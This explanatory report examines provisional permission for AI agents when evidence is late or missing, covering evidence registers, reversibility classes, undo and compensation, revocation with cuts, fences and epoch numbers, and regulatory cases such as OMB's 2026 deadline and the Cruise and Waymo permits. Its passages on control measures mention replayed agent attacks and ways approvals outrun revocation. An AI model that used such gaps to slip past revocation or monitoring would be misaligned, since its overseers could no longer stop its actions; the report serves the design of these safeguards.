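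The 5% share is still useful because sixty attempts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%, and because it limits the damage from a fault that nobody thought to test for.

### Evidence that expires

Even good evidence goes out of date when someone changes the system. R-BED keeps a register with an entry for each piece of evidence. The entry states the claim the evidence supports, the exact configuration tested, the components it depends on, the date and the owner. It also gives a review date and sometimes a final expiry date.

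When a component changes, the owner looks up the effect in a table:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

A review means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked for a retest can support the existing permission until a set deadline, but it cannot support a new permission. If evidence becomes invalid, any claim that rests on it returns to unresolved. The register never changes the permission by itself, so whoever authorised the system must then reconsider it.

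For the invented agent, Srivastava works out what four changes would do to four pieces of evidence:

| Change | Over-limit refund test | Monitoring drill | Account-access test | Detection-time drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to the instructions | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change to the account-access check | No effect | No effect | Retest | No effect |
| Minor model update | Retest | No effect | Review | No effect |
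| Major model change | Invalid | Review | Retest | No effect |

This saves a team from repeating every test after every change, but the results depend on how the team declares its dependencies. If it declares none, any change larger than a patch triggers a retest, which is a sensible default. However, a team could avoid work by calling most of its dependencies peripheral. The table also doesn't account for the cumulative effect of many patches, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set a limit.

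The register handles a late log through its review and expiry dates, because a late log is not a change to a component. Suppose the retailer's last file arrived at 08:00, and the retailer treats it as due for review at 10:00 and expired at 14:00. From 10:00 the file can still support the €100 limit but not a higher one, so the planned increase to €250 has to wait. At 14:00 the claim that refunds are within the limit becomes unresolved, and the €100 permission ends because under R-BED a permission cannot outlast the evidence it depends on. The head of payments would therefore have faced the decision at 14:00 rather than 15:00, with a rule already in place.

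R-BED is designed for evidence that arrives less often than hourly. The default maximum length of a permission ranges from 90 days to a year, depending on the risk, and each renewal needs a new record. With hourly files, software would have to issue the renewals, and a person would step in only when a file failed to arrive.

Nobody has tested R-BED in the field. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses that might be false, including that reviewers would agree on the statuses and that teams would have the resources to keep the records. Srivastava also acknowledges that a record can satisfy all eight rules and still describe an unsafe system.

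### Certificates for deployment

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate that hospitals, insurers and regulators could check before they let an AI system run. Unlike R-BED, which deliberately produces no scores, the scheme scores each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability. The paper defines risk as expected harm, so a high score presumably means low risk. The system has to reach the threshold on all five, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. With a threshold of 70, an agent that scored 60 for auditability and 90, 85, 80 and 95 on the other four would be refused, despite an average of 82.

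The two proposals also treat missing evidence differently. Saparning's software checks that all the required evidence is present before it calculates any score. If something is missing, it refuses the deployment or refers it to a person, depending on the policy. A system can be "approved with conditions", such as extra logging or a human veto, but only after passing this check, so it ordinarily cannot start work while evidence is still missing.

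The authority can later suspend or revoke the certificate if the evidence turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete. Each certificate has an expiry date, and a public log shows whether it is still valid. Anyone who relied on the refund agent could see within minutes that its certificate was suspended. But Saparning does not distinguish a forged log from a late one, or say how long a suspension for incomplete evidence should last, so the retailer would still need a rule for the gateway's file. This too is a proposal, and Saparning reports no field test.

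### Flying with a broken recorder

US aviation law lets some aircraft fly for up to 15 days while a flight data recorder or cockpit voice recorder is broken or away for repair (*14 CFR 91.609*, eCFR, *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders*). The maintenance records must show the date of the failure, and a notice saying the recorder isn't working must be in view of the pilot. The operator may take up to 15 more days if a certificated pilot or an authorised mechanic certifies in the records that the repair or replacement needs the extra time.

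Airlines and other commercial operators do not get the 15 days. They may finish a flight if the recorder fails after take-off, and may fly the aircraft to a place that can make the repair. Private operators once had neither permission, so under a strict reading of the rule they would have had to land as soon as a recorder failed.

The rule makes sense because pilots don't use a flight recorder to fly, so a broken one doesn't make a crash more likely. It does make a crash harder for investigators to explain and learn from, and that loss is presumably greater for airlines, which carry more people. A missing gateway file doesn't cause wrongful refunds either, but the retailer uses the file to catch them the same day, so a 15-day allowance would be far too long.

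Several details would transfer well to AI systems. The time limit starts when the recorder fails, not when someone reports the failure. The people operating the aircraft can see that the recorder is off. The time limit can be extended only once, and a qualified person must sign the extension. R-BED does not limit how many times an organisation can renew a restricted permission.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, deals with a much shorter gap. In its original design, a log that receives a new certificate returns a signed promise to publish it within a fixed time, usually 24 hours, and browsers accept the certificate based on that promise. If the certificate is not published by then, anyone who holds the promise can prove that the log missed the deadline, and browser makers can stop trusting the log.

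The retailer could similarly ask the gateway to return a signed receipt immediately for every refund, with the payment's number and the time by which it will appear in a file. At 15:00 the retailer would still lack the files, but it would know that the gateway had recorded each payment and could not later deny having received it. The retailer would still eventually need the files to find any payments the agent made without keeping the receipt.

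### The US deadline of April 2026

OMB's grace period ended on 3 April 2026, and agencies had to "safely discontinue" using any high-impact AI that did not meet the minimum practices by then. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened after the site contacted 28 agencies.

Some agencies did what the memo required. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. The deadline evidently led some agencies to finish the work or stop using the systems.

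Other agencies kept systems running with gaps in oversight. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the monitoring was unfinished and the independent review had not happened. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an updated inventory.

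The Justice Department's January inventory listed nine deployed high-impact AI uses at the FBI, and the bureau had not completed any of the requirements for any of them, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The department still had no updated inventory in August, so the public cannot tell whether the FBI has done the work since January.

An inspector general reviewed five high-impact AI uses deployed at the Internal Revenue Service and found no documented impact assessment for two of them. The other three had assessments that followed older guidance. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that the agency agreed to finish the assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Here a missing document is enough to show noncompliance, even if the agency checked its data carefully,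 because the memo requires the assessment itself to be in writing.

Agencies could also avoid the deadline by reclassifying their systems. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. This may have been correct, since AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision. But the agency that decides whether a system is high-impact is also the one that would have to switch it off.

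FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares the inventory the department published in July with the January version. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had moved a tool that reads licence plates back to pilot status, although it had been operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices. The agency gave no reason for the change and deleted the entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in progress".

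Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers, again without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard entries it had already filled in. Outsiders noticed only because they had the January version.

Agencies hardly used waivers, unlike the other exits. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department did not class as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because they take more work than reclassifying a system. The chief AI officer has to justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary. Reclassifying a system requires a written determination only if the system belongs to a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact.

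Reclassification can also happen across the whole government. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that followed this advice wouldn't have to produce evidence under the minimum practices for those uses.

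### When provisional becomes permanent

The main objection to provisional permission is that nobody enforces the expiry date. By the time it arrives, people depend on the system, staff have forgotten how to work without it, and stopping looks more drastic than one more extension. The federal deadline gives this objection some support, because several agencies missed it by months and the memo left it to each agency to switch off its own systems.

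Drug regulators have faced the same problem for longer. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions. A company can sell the drug on the basis of an early measure, such as tumour shrinkage, but must run a trial to confirm the benefit. The agency approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit. The company contested the agency's effort to withdraw approval, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

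The evidence did arrive in that case, so the weak point was the expiry clause, which let approval continue until the agency had won its argument for ending it. If approval had lapsed when the trial failed, the company would have had to argue for restoring it. With automatic expiry, though, patients would lose a useful drug whenever a sound trial ran late or a poor one produced the wrong result.

In December 2022 Congress gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing such drugs and let it require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. The second change is more useful for AI, because it is much easier to insist on evidence before the permission starts than after people have come to rely on it. The retailer can apply the same idea at 15:00 by checking that the gateway is still recording payments. If it isn't, the files will never arrive, and a permission that depends on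 them would not really be provisional.

The holder also needs a reason to want the full permission. A company with accelerated approval can already sell its drug, so it may gain little from finishing the trial quickly. A federal agency could use its AI at full scale throughout the grace period. The €20 limit gives the retailer a stronger incentive, because staff have to approve larger refunds by hand until someone gets the files from the gateway. If the limit were €95, few people at the retailer would notice the difference, and the files could stay missing for weeks.

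The agency or company that benefits from the system should not be able to change the category that triggers the deadline. R-BED classifies a system by the harm it could do before any safeguards, so adding a safeguard cannot lower its class, but someone could still misjudge the harm. A simple precaution would be to keep the original deadline in force until someone outside the team has approved the new classification in writing. Under that rule, the licence-plate tool would still have had to meet the April deadline, regardless of its entry in the July inventory.

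## Reversible actions and revocation that arrives in time

The head of payments can cut the refund limit at noon and restore it at one o'clock, so the permission decision is easy to reverse. But neither change recovers a €90 refund that the agent paid to the wrong customer at 11:40.

Reversing a decision doesn't always reverse its consequences. A hospital can switch its triage tool back on after an hour's suspension, but a patient whose bleeding nobody noticed during that hour may have died. Conversely, an owner who revokes an agent's permission may take weeks to approve a new one, even if the agent has only drafted emails and there is nothing to undo.

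### Four classes of action

In R-BED, Srivastava assigns every action an agent can take to one of four reversibility classes. The permission then states the class from which a person must approve the action. For the retailer's agent, the classes might look like this:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No external effect | The agent drafts an email that nobody sends |
| R1 | Automatically reversible | It changes a delivery note in a database that keeps every earlier version |
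| R2 | Reversible only with effort or compensation | It pays €90 to the wrong customer, and staff have to ask for the money back |
| R3 | Irreversible | It publishes a password |

A deleted database could be R1 or R3, depending on whether someone has a backup.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a similar scheme with five classes. Its R3 means "hard to recover" and its R4 means "irreversible", so the labels don't match R-BED's. The paper gives three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the agent or its operator must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A published password fails the third condition even if the agent deletes the post a minute later.

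Classifying actions is harder than it looks in the table. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 agent tools, and one of them later reviewed a sample with an AI assistant. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change. An action's class can also depend on the surrounding software. When the researchers closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, Chromium and Firefox recovered the text but Safari did not.

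They also replayed recorded agent runs to see when a reversibility rule would have required approval. The rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could tie to a particular action, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have paused 18. In harmless runs, the reversibility rule would have added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. However, all 11 extra pauses in the attacks depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and nobody tested how people would have answered the requests.

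### Undo, compensation and damage limits

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for giving language-model agents an undo function. Their software carries out an action, shows the user the result and lets the user keep or reverse it. They argue that people find it much easier to judge a result than to check the code before it runs.

GoEX offers two ways to undo changes to a database. A language model can write a reverse command for each command, and GoEX tests the reverse command on a small mock-up of the database. Or the database can hold the change open until the user confirms it or rolls it back. Holding the change open guarantees that the user can undo it, but it uses more computing power and can make other users wait. GoEX uses the version-control system Git to undo changes to files.

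Some actions cannot be undone. An email cannot be recalled after a short period, so Patil and colleagues limit the possible damage instead, for example by letting the agent read emails but not send them. For other online services, GoEX keeps a table of which reverse commands have worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once. One mistake is acceptable with a misplaced Slack message but not with a company's only customer database.

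Later systems rely more on compensation, which makes up for an action without necessarily restoring the earlier state. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to the saga, a database technique from 1987 that splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If an agent books a courier, pays a refund and then fails to update the stock list, the software reclaims the refund and cancels the courier, in that order, but the retailer may still owe a cancellation fee.

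In SagaLLM (2025), a language model works out the compensating actions while it plans the job. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions, which a separate undo agent reverses. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on prompts to find each compensating action and its inputs, so the model can invent them. For example, a model reversing a €90 refund could reclaim €900, leaving the retailer with a second error to fix.

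Tallam proposes that a rule allowing an action should also specify how to compensate for it, and that actions nobody can compensate for should need explicit authorisation. Such designs are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Undoing an action without its record

To reclaim 40 duplicate refunds, the retailer needs to know who received each one and how much. If it loses both the agent's log and the gateway's file, its bank balance may show that money is missing but not who received it. Losing both records can therefore turn an R2 action into an R3 action, even though the bank would still accept a repayment.

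A late log can also make an action harder to reverse. Suppose the gateway can cancel a refund automatically until 18:00, when the bank settles the day's payments. If the missing log files arrive at 15:30, the retailer can cancel the duplicate refunds. If the files arrive at 19:00, staff have to write to 40 customers, some of whom won't reply.

It is safest to secure the record before acting. Waghmare and Sufi count an edit to a private file as restorable only if the software has confirmed that it saved a copy first. In every test where the software could not save a copy, it treated the edit as irreversible and withheld it.

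Restoring even a perfect copy of the earlier state can erase work that other people have done since. In the same tests, the agent edited a file, a colleague edited it afterwards, and the software then restored the saved copy, which erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful method compared the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

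A database test produced a loss that would be harder to notice. The agent created a table, someone else added a row, and the undo deleted the table, including that row. The database then matched its original state, so anyone comparing the two would have concluded that the undo had worked. A safe undo therefore also needs a record of what happened after the agent acted.

### When revocation comes too late

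Revoking a permission may not prevent further damage, because work already under way may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels an agent's task, revokes its access token and confirms that its program has exited. But a queue has already accepted a message from the agent, and a worker on another machine can still act on it.

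The proposed remedy has two parts. A cut stops anyone from issuing new authority under the old permission, and a fence at each system that carries out actions rejects work that still relies on that permission. In tests, cancellation alone let an already scheduled action through in both runs, and a cut without a fence let one through in the only run. With both in place, the system rejected the action in two ordinary runs, after a restart, and when an outdated process tried to carry it out. The tests involved no outside providers, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how it would perform with a real payment company.

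Zhu and Wang also require evidence that the revocation has worked. If a provider does not report back, the result stays "indeterminate" no matter how much time passes. The retailer should likewise not assume that the refunds have stopped just because it has sent the order to stop them.

For the refund agent, the missing record would probably cause most of the delay. Suppose a fault starts at 10:00 and costs about €417 an hour, as in the earlier example. The files that reveal it arrive at 15:30, the head of payments takes 20 minutes to decide, and the revocation takes 10 minutes to reach every system. By then the fault has cost about €2,500. Instant revocation would save only about €70, while getting the files two hours earlier would save more than €830.

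### Permission with an epoch number

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to stop outdated approvals automatically. The software works out what an agent may do from the current evidence, in three steps:

1. It keeps only evidence that is both valid and applicable. A test of a trading agent in calm markets remains valid during a crash, but it no longer applies.
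2. It determines which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports.
3. It applies the owner's policy to those claims to set the agent's permission, which can never exceed a ceiling the owner has declared.

Each version of the permission has an epoch number, which rises by one when, and only when, the permission changes in either direction. Every approved action carries the number under which the software approved it, and a gate rejects the action if that number is no longer current.

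In Shajari's illustration, the software approves an order under epoch 41 and queues it. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. When the order reaches the gate, the gate rejects it, and the agent has to apply for a new approval under the lower limit. Nobody has edited the policy, so a system that checked only for policy changes would have let the order through.

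The gate would also reject a €90 refund approved at 11:55 and still in the queue when the retailer cuts the limit to €20 at noon. But it would reject a €15 refund from the same queue too, which is within the new limit, because the number covers the whole permission. An attacker could exploit this by planting alarming evidence that leads to repeated cuts in the permission, each of which cancels pending work.

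Shajari tested a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The market moves outside the conditions in which the agent was tested, then returns | The maximum order falls from $10,000 to $1,000 and live trading stops; the software later restores both |
| Two owners with different policies face the same change | One policy allows $1,000 and no live trading, the other $5,000 with live trading |
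| Someone changes the colour theme of a dashboard | The epoch number stays the same |
| The agent presents an order from epoch 1 during epoch 2 | The gate rejects it before it reaches the broker |

These results show that the prototype follows its own rules, but the tests did not include the queue in the illustration or a permission that changes after the gate's check and before the broker accepts the order. To close that gap, a real broker would have to check the number as part of accepting the order. Shajari did not compare the prototype with other systems that update permissions continuously.

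The tests also fed each change directly to the software, whereas a real monitor has to detect it first. As Shajari acknowledges, an epoch check cannot catch a change that nobody has observed. If the refund agent's fault starts at 10:00 and the files arrive at 15:30, the epoch stays at 41 for five and a half hours and the gate passes every refund within the limit. The retailer can shorten this period by letting its last file expire as evidence at 14:00, as it would under R-BED, so that epoch 42 begins then even if nobody knows about the fault.

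### When the revocation notice is the late record

The gate must also receive notice that epoch 42 has begun. If it loses its connection at 13:55, it will keep accepting approvals from epoch 41. Shajari proposes that the gate refuse consequential actions, or request a fresh authorisation, if it cannot confirm the current epoch number within a set time.

Web browsers have long had the same problem with certificates. A certificate confirms that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. If someone steals the key, the issuing authority can revoke the certificate, but browsers have to find out. Traditionally, they downloaded a list of revoked certificates or queried the authority's server about each one. If the server did not respond, a browser with a soft-fail check loaded the site anyway, while one with a hard-fail check refused.

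Most browsers chose soft-fail, a form of failing open. With hard-fail, an outage at one authority could block every site that used its certificates. Hard-fail could also keep guests from logging in to hotel Wi-Fi, because the login page may need a certificate check that the network blocks until they have logged in.

Soft-fail is weak because a thief who can intercept someone's connection can usually block the revocation check too. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared it to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. In 2012 Google began to drop most of these online checks from Chrome and send the browser a list of important revocations instead. Because the list arrives in advance, blocking a single check no longer helps the thief, but the list covers only some certificates and may be out of date.

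Another solution is to make certificates expire sooner, so that a late or lost revocation notice matters less. In 2025 browser makers and certificate authorities agreed to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029. The retailer could give the agent a permission that lasts 15 minutes and renews automatically. Once the retailer stopped renewing it, a fault costing €417 an hour could cost at most about €104 more, even if no revocation notice arrived. But if the renewal service failed, refunds would stop within 15 minutes, much as they would with a hard-fail check.

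The retailer can set different rules for different actions. When the gate cannot confirm the current epoch, it could let the agent draft emails and update delivery notes, but hold refunds for a few minutes and refuse anything irreversible.

### The value of waiting for information

Economists have an argument for this extra caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land whose value is uncertain. Someone who preserves the land now can still develop it later, but development can't be undone. If better information is coming, keeping both choices open has a value of its own, called quasi-option value, even to someone who is indifferent to risk.

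OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a two-period model, which also works for the retailer. Suppose the agent proposes to delete an old payments database. Deleting it now would save €200 in storage this week and €200 next week. The missing gateway files will arrive at the end of this week, and there is a 20% chance that they will reveal faulty refunds. If they do, the retailer will need the database next week to trace the customers, and having it will be worth €1,500. Otherwise the database is worthless.

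| Plan | This week | Next week | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | €200 | €200 | **€400** |
| Commit to keeping it | €0 | 0.2 × €1,500 = €300 | **€300** |
| Wait for the files, then decide | €0 | 0.2 × €1,500 + 0.8 × €200 = €460 | **€460** |

A retailer that compared only the first two plans would delete the database. Waiting is better because the retailer can then keep the database if it turns out to be useful and delete it if not. The quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments, or €460 − €400 = €60.

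Waiting can be worthwhile if the files are late, but not if they are missing, because the retailer will then still know nothing next week and will keep the database, for an expected €300. If q is the chance that the files arrive in time, waiting is worth €300 + €160q, which exceeds €400 only if q is above 62.5%.

The decision also depends on the other estimates. If the chance of faulty refunds were 10% instead of 20%, waiting would be worth €330, so the retailer should delete the database now. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

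### When waiting is irreversible too

Waiting can also close off choices. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where a government that postpones action avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet keeps warming in the meantime. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A rule against all irreversible steps would therefore forbid waiting as well as acting.

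The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree and warns that delaying can mean missing an opportunity. An agent defending a company's network may have only minutes to disconnect an infected machine before the infection spreads. Disconnecting it might destroy unsaved work, but if the agent waits for a complete log, the infection could reach every other machine.

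The objection can change which choice is best in the database example. Suppose the database has a security flaw that engineers will fix at the end of the week, and until then there is a 5% chance that thieves will copy it, at a cost of €1,500. This risk lowers the expected value of waiting by €75, from €460 to €385, so deleting the database immediately is better. But if the retailer can take the database offline for €30, waiting is worth €430 and is again the best choice.

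## Restricted and suspended permits: Waymo and Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for driverless cars. In October 2023 it suspended two permits held by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after a crash and a dispute over missing footage. In November 2026 it barred Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, from freeways because its cars kept driving into roadworks. Nobody disputed how Waymo's cars had driven, but the Cruise case involved both dangerous driving and a gap in the evidence, so comparing the two helps to show how much such a gap can justify by itself.

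### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull the car over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day and played them video from the car's cameras. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. Cruise disputed this account and said it had shown the DMV the whole video at the meeting.

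The DMV suspended the permits on 24 October. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds:

- The vehicles' performance showed that they were not safe for the public's operation.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about the safety of its technology.
- An act or omission by Cruise made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public.
- Cruise was engaging in a practice that required immediate suspension to protect people on the road.

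The suspension had no end date and covered Cruise's permits for deployment, meaning service outside a testing programme, and for testing without a driver. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver, who could have stopped the car from pulling over and got out to look underneath. Requiring a safety driver therefore dealt well with the driving fault, but less well with the misrepresentation, because the DMV would still have depended on Cruise to report what happened in those tests.

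### What investigators found later

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024. The firm found that the employees who met officials on 3 October already knew about the dragging. They meant to play the full video and let the officials draw their own conclusions. They did not describe the dragging aloud, and internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of the video clearly. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not conclude that the employees had set out to deceive anyone.

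Cruise also left the dragging out of written crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. A bad connection could explain why officials missed part of a video, but not why the written reports were incomplete. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over those reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides separately from the DMV, had already settled with Cruise for $112,500 over the same omission. The law firm's mild finding on intent deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation, and Cruise's later admission is evidence of intent for at least one written report.

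The three penalties total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the value of the permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. A California State Assembly paper describes Cruise as the only company to have lost both its deployment and driverless testing permits.

### If the video had only been late

If Cruise had told the DMV on 3 October that its car had dragged the woman, and had promised to send the rest of the video later, the misrepresentation ground would not have applied. The other three could still have applied, since they can rest on how the car drove. The DMV could also have acted sooner, because it would have known about the dragging ten days before the full video arrived.

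Suppose instead that nobody at Cruise had known about the dragging, and the end of the video had not finished uploading. Until it arrived, the DMV would have known only that another driver's car had thrown a woman in front of a robotaxi, which had braked and run over her. The DMV could not have determined whether the robotaxi behaved safely after the impact. That would have justified an urgent request for the footage, and perhaps safety drivers in the cars for a few days, but hardly an open-ended suspension.

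In both versions, the driving would have to support the suspension. The actual dates fit this reading. The DMV had held the full video for 11 days when it suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, so a still-missing record was not the reason for the suspension.

The misrepresentation still mattered, because the driving fault was probably rare. In a recall the following month, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver. If the DMV had trusted Cruise's reports, it might reasonably have allowed limited service while engineers repaired the software. But most of what the DMV knew about Cruise's driving came from Cruise, which had hidden one dragging and could have hidden other incidents.

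### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company must test with a safety driver, then test without one, and only then apply to deploy. Each testing stage requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. In August the Teamsters, the transport workers' union, announced a lawsuit seeking to repeal the truck rules, arguing that the DMV adopted them through a flawed process (Teamsters, 2026).

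The California DMV is strict about missing evidence before it grants a permit. Under its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an application expires if it is still incomplete after a year. A truck maker can count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states towards either testing stage, but only if it sends California all the reports the state requires for that testing.

Testing permits last two years under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, but a deployment permit remains in force until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up. The DMV therefore has to notice a problem and act to stop a deployment, whereas under R-BED a permission lapses unless somebody renews it on current evidence.

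To notice problems, the DMV relies on four main kinds of record:

- **Collision reports**, which the company sends on the same timetable as its federal crash reports.
- **Quarterly reports** of miles driven and of cars that got stuck in a traffic lane. Makers of cars that still need a person ready to take over also report system failures.
- **Notices of noncompliance**, which police have been able to issue since 1 July 2026 when they see a driverless car break a traffic law.
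- **Replies to information requests**, in which the DMV can ask for video, locations, software versions and a list of similar incidents.

A company with no stuck cars must state in its quarterly report that it had none, which lets the DMV distinguish a quarter without any from a missing report. But if a car gets stuck on 1 July, the DMV may not read about it until 30 September, even if the report is on time.

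The police notice is an independent record. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review. If there was no traffic stop, the officer must also send a copy directly to the DMV. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's insurance papers or hands it to a company representative. The rules do not require the officer to send the DMV a copy in that case, so the DMV depends on the company to forward evidence against itself.

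The information requests have no fixed deadline. A company must make a good-faith effort to reply within a "reasonable time", which depends on the issue and the size of the request. The DMV can demand a faster answer if it suspects an imminent hazard.

The DMV also chose to require less information in advance partly because it would receive records later. It had proposed that truck makers submit every route their vehicles would use, but dropped the idea after companies objected to the burden. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says it can rely instead on the safety case, monthly or quarterly data, and information requests. If those data arrive late, the DMV lacks part of what it accepted in place of the routes.

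The new rules might not have preserved the footage that Cruise's critics wanted. Every deployed car must carry a recorder that stores sensor data in a read-only format, and the company must keep the data for three years after a collision. But the rules require data only from before the collision, covering at least 30 seconds, and Cruise's car dragged the woman afterward. The DMV can still ask for later footage if the company kept it.

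### When a report is late or a request goes unanswered

The California DMV's deployment rules separate failures that require 30 days' written notice from those that allow the DMV to act at once:

| Failure | Ground in the rules | Earliest action |
|---|---|---|
| A quarterly or collision report is late | Breach of any provision on deployment | After 30 days' notice |
| The company ignores an information request, or answers late or in the wrong form | Failure to respond in the time or manner specified | After 30 days' notice |
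| A report contains incorrect or misleading data | Incorrect or misleading information in any submission | After 30 days' notice |
| The company misrepresents the safety of its driving system | Misrepresentation | Immediately |
| The cars pose an imminent hazard | Imminent hazard | Immediately |

Late crash reports, which led federal regulators to open an investigation of Tesla in 2025, have no separate ground in the table and fall under the general one in the first row. In every row the DMV "may" act but does not have to. A company with an overdue report can therefore keep its cars on the road for at least another month, and it will presumably keep its permit if it sends the report in that time. In effect, California's system fails open when a record is late, and the time limit starts only when an official decides to send the notice.

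That seems reasonable for a quarterly mileage report. It would be too slow for video of a car dragging someone, but in that case the DMV could rely on the last row instead. Article 3.7 defines an imminent hazard as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the DMV acts "before an investigation of the risk can be completed". This definition lets the DMV decide on partial evidence, but it still requires some evidence of danger, and a missing record isn't evidence of danger.

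Under these rules, the DMV could have given Cruise 30 days' notice if the video had merely been late. Once officials concluded that Cruise had misrepresented what the car did, they could have suspended its permit the same day. The rules are less clear about a misleading safety report, which could fit both the third and fourth rows. A company accused of misleading the DMV would argue for the row that requires 30 days' notice.

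When a problem does not call for a full suspension or revocation, the DMV can also reduce the number of cars, the area, the types of road or the hours, or require a person in the car. A revoked permit in California looks much like one suspended with no end date, because the same grounds support suspension and revocation, and the DMV must lift either one when it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies.

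### Waymo's year on the freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed and later updated, describes the first problems. The main accounts of events in the autumn are KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

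| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass closure signs and enter roadworks. Waymo limits freeway driving until it has added safeguards |
| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the software on 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software, and starts to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
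| From 1 October | Eleven cars enter closed freeway lanes by the time of the next recall |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo narrows its freeway operations |
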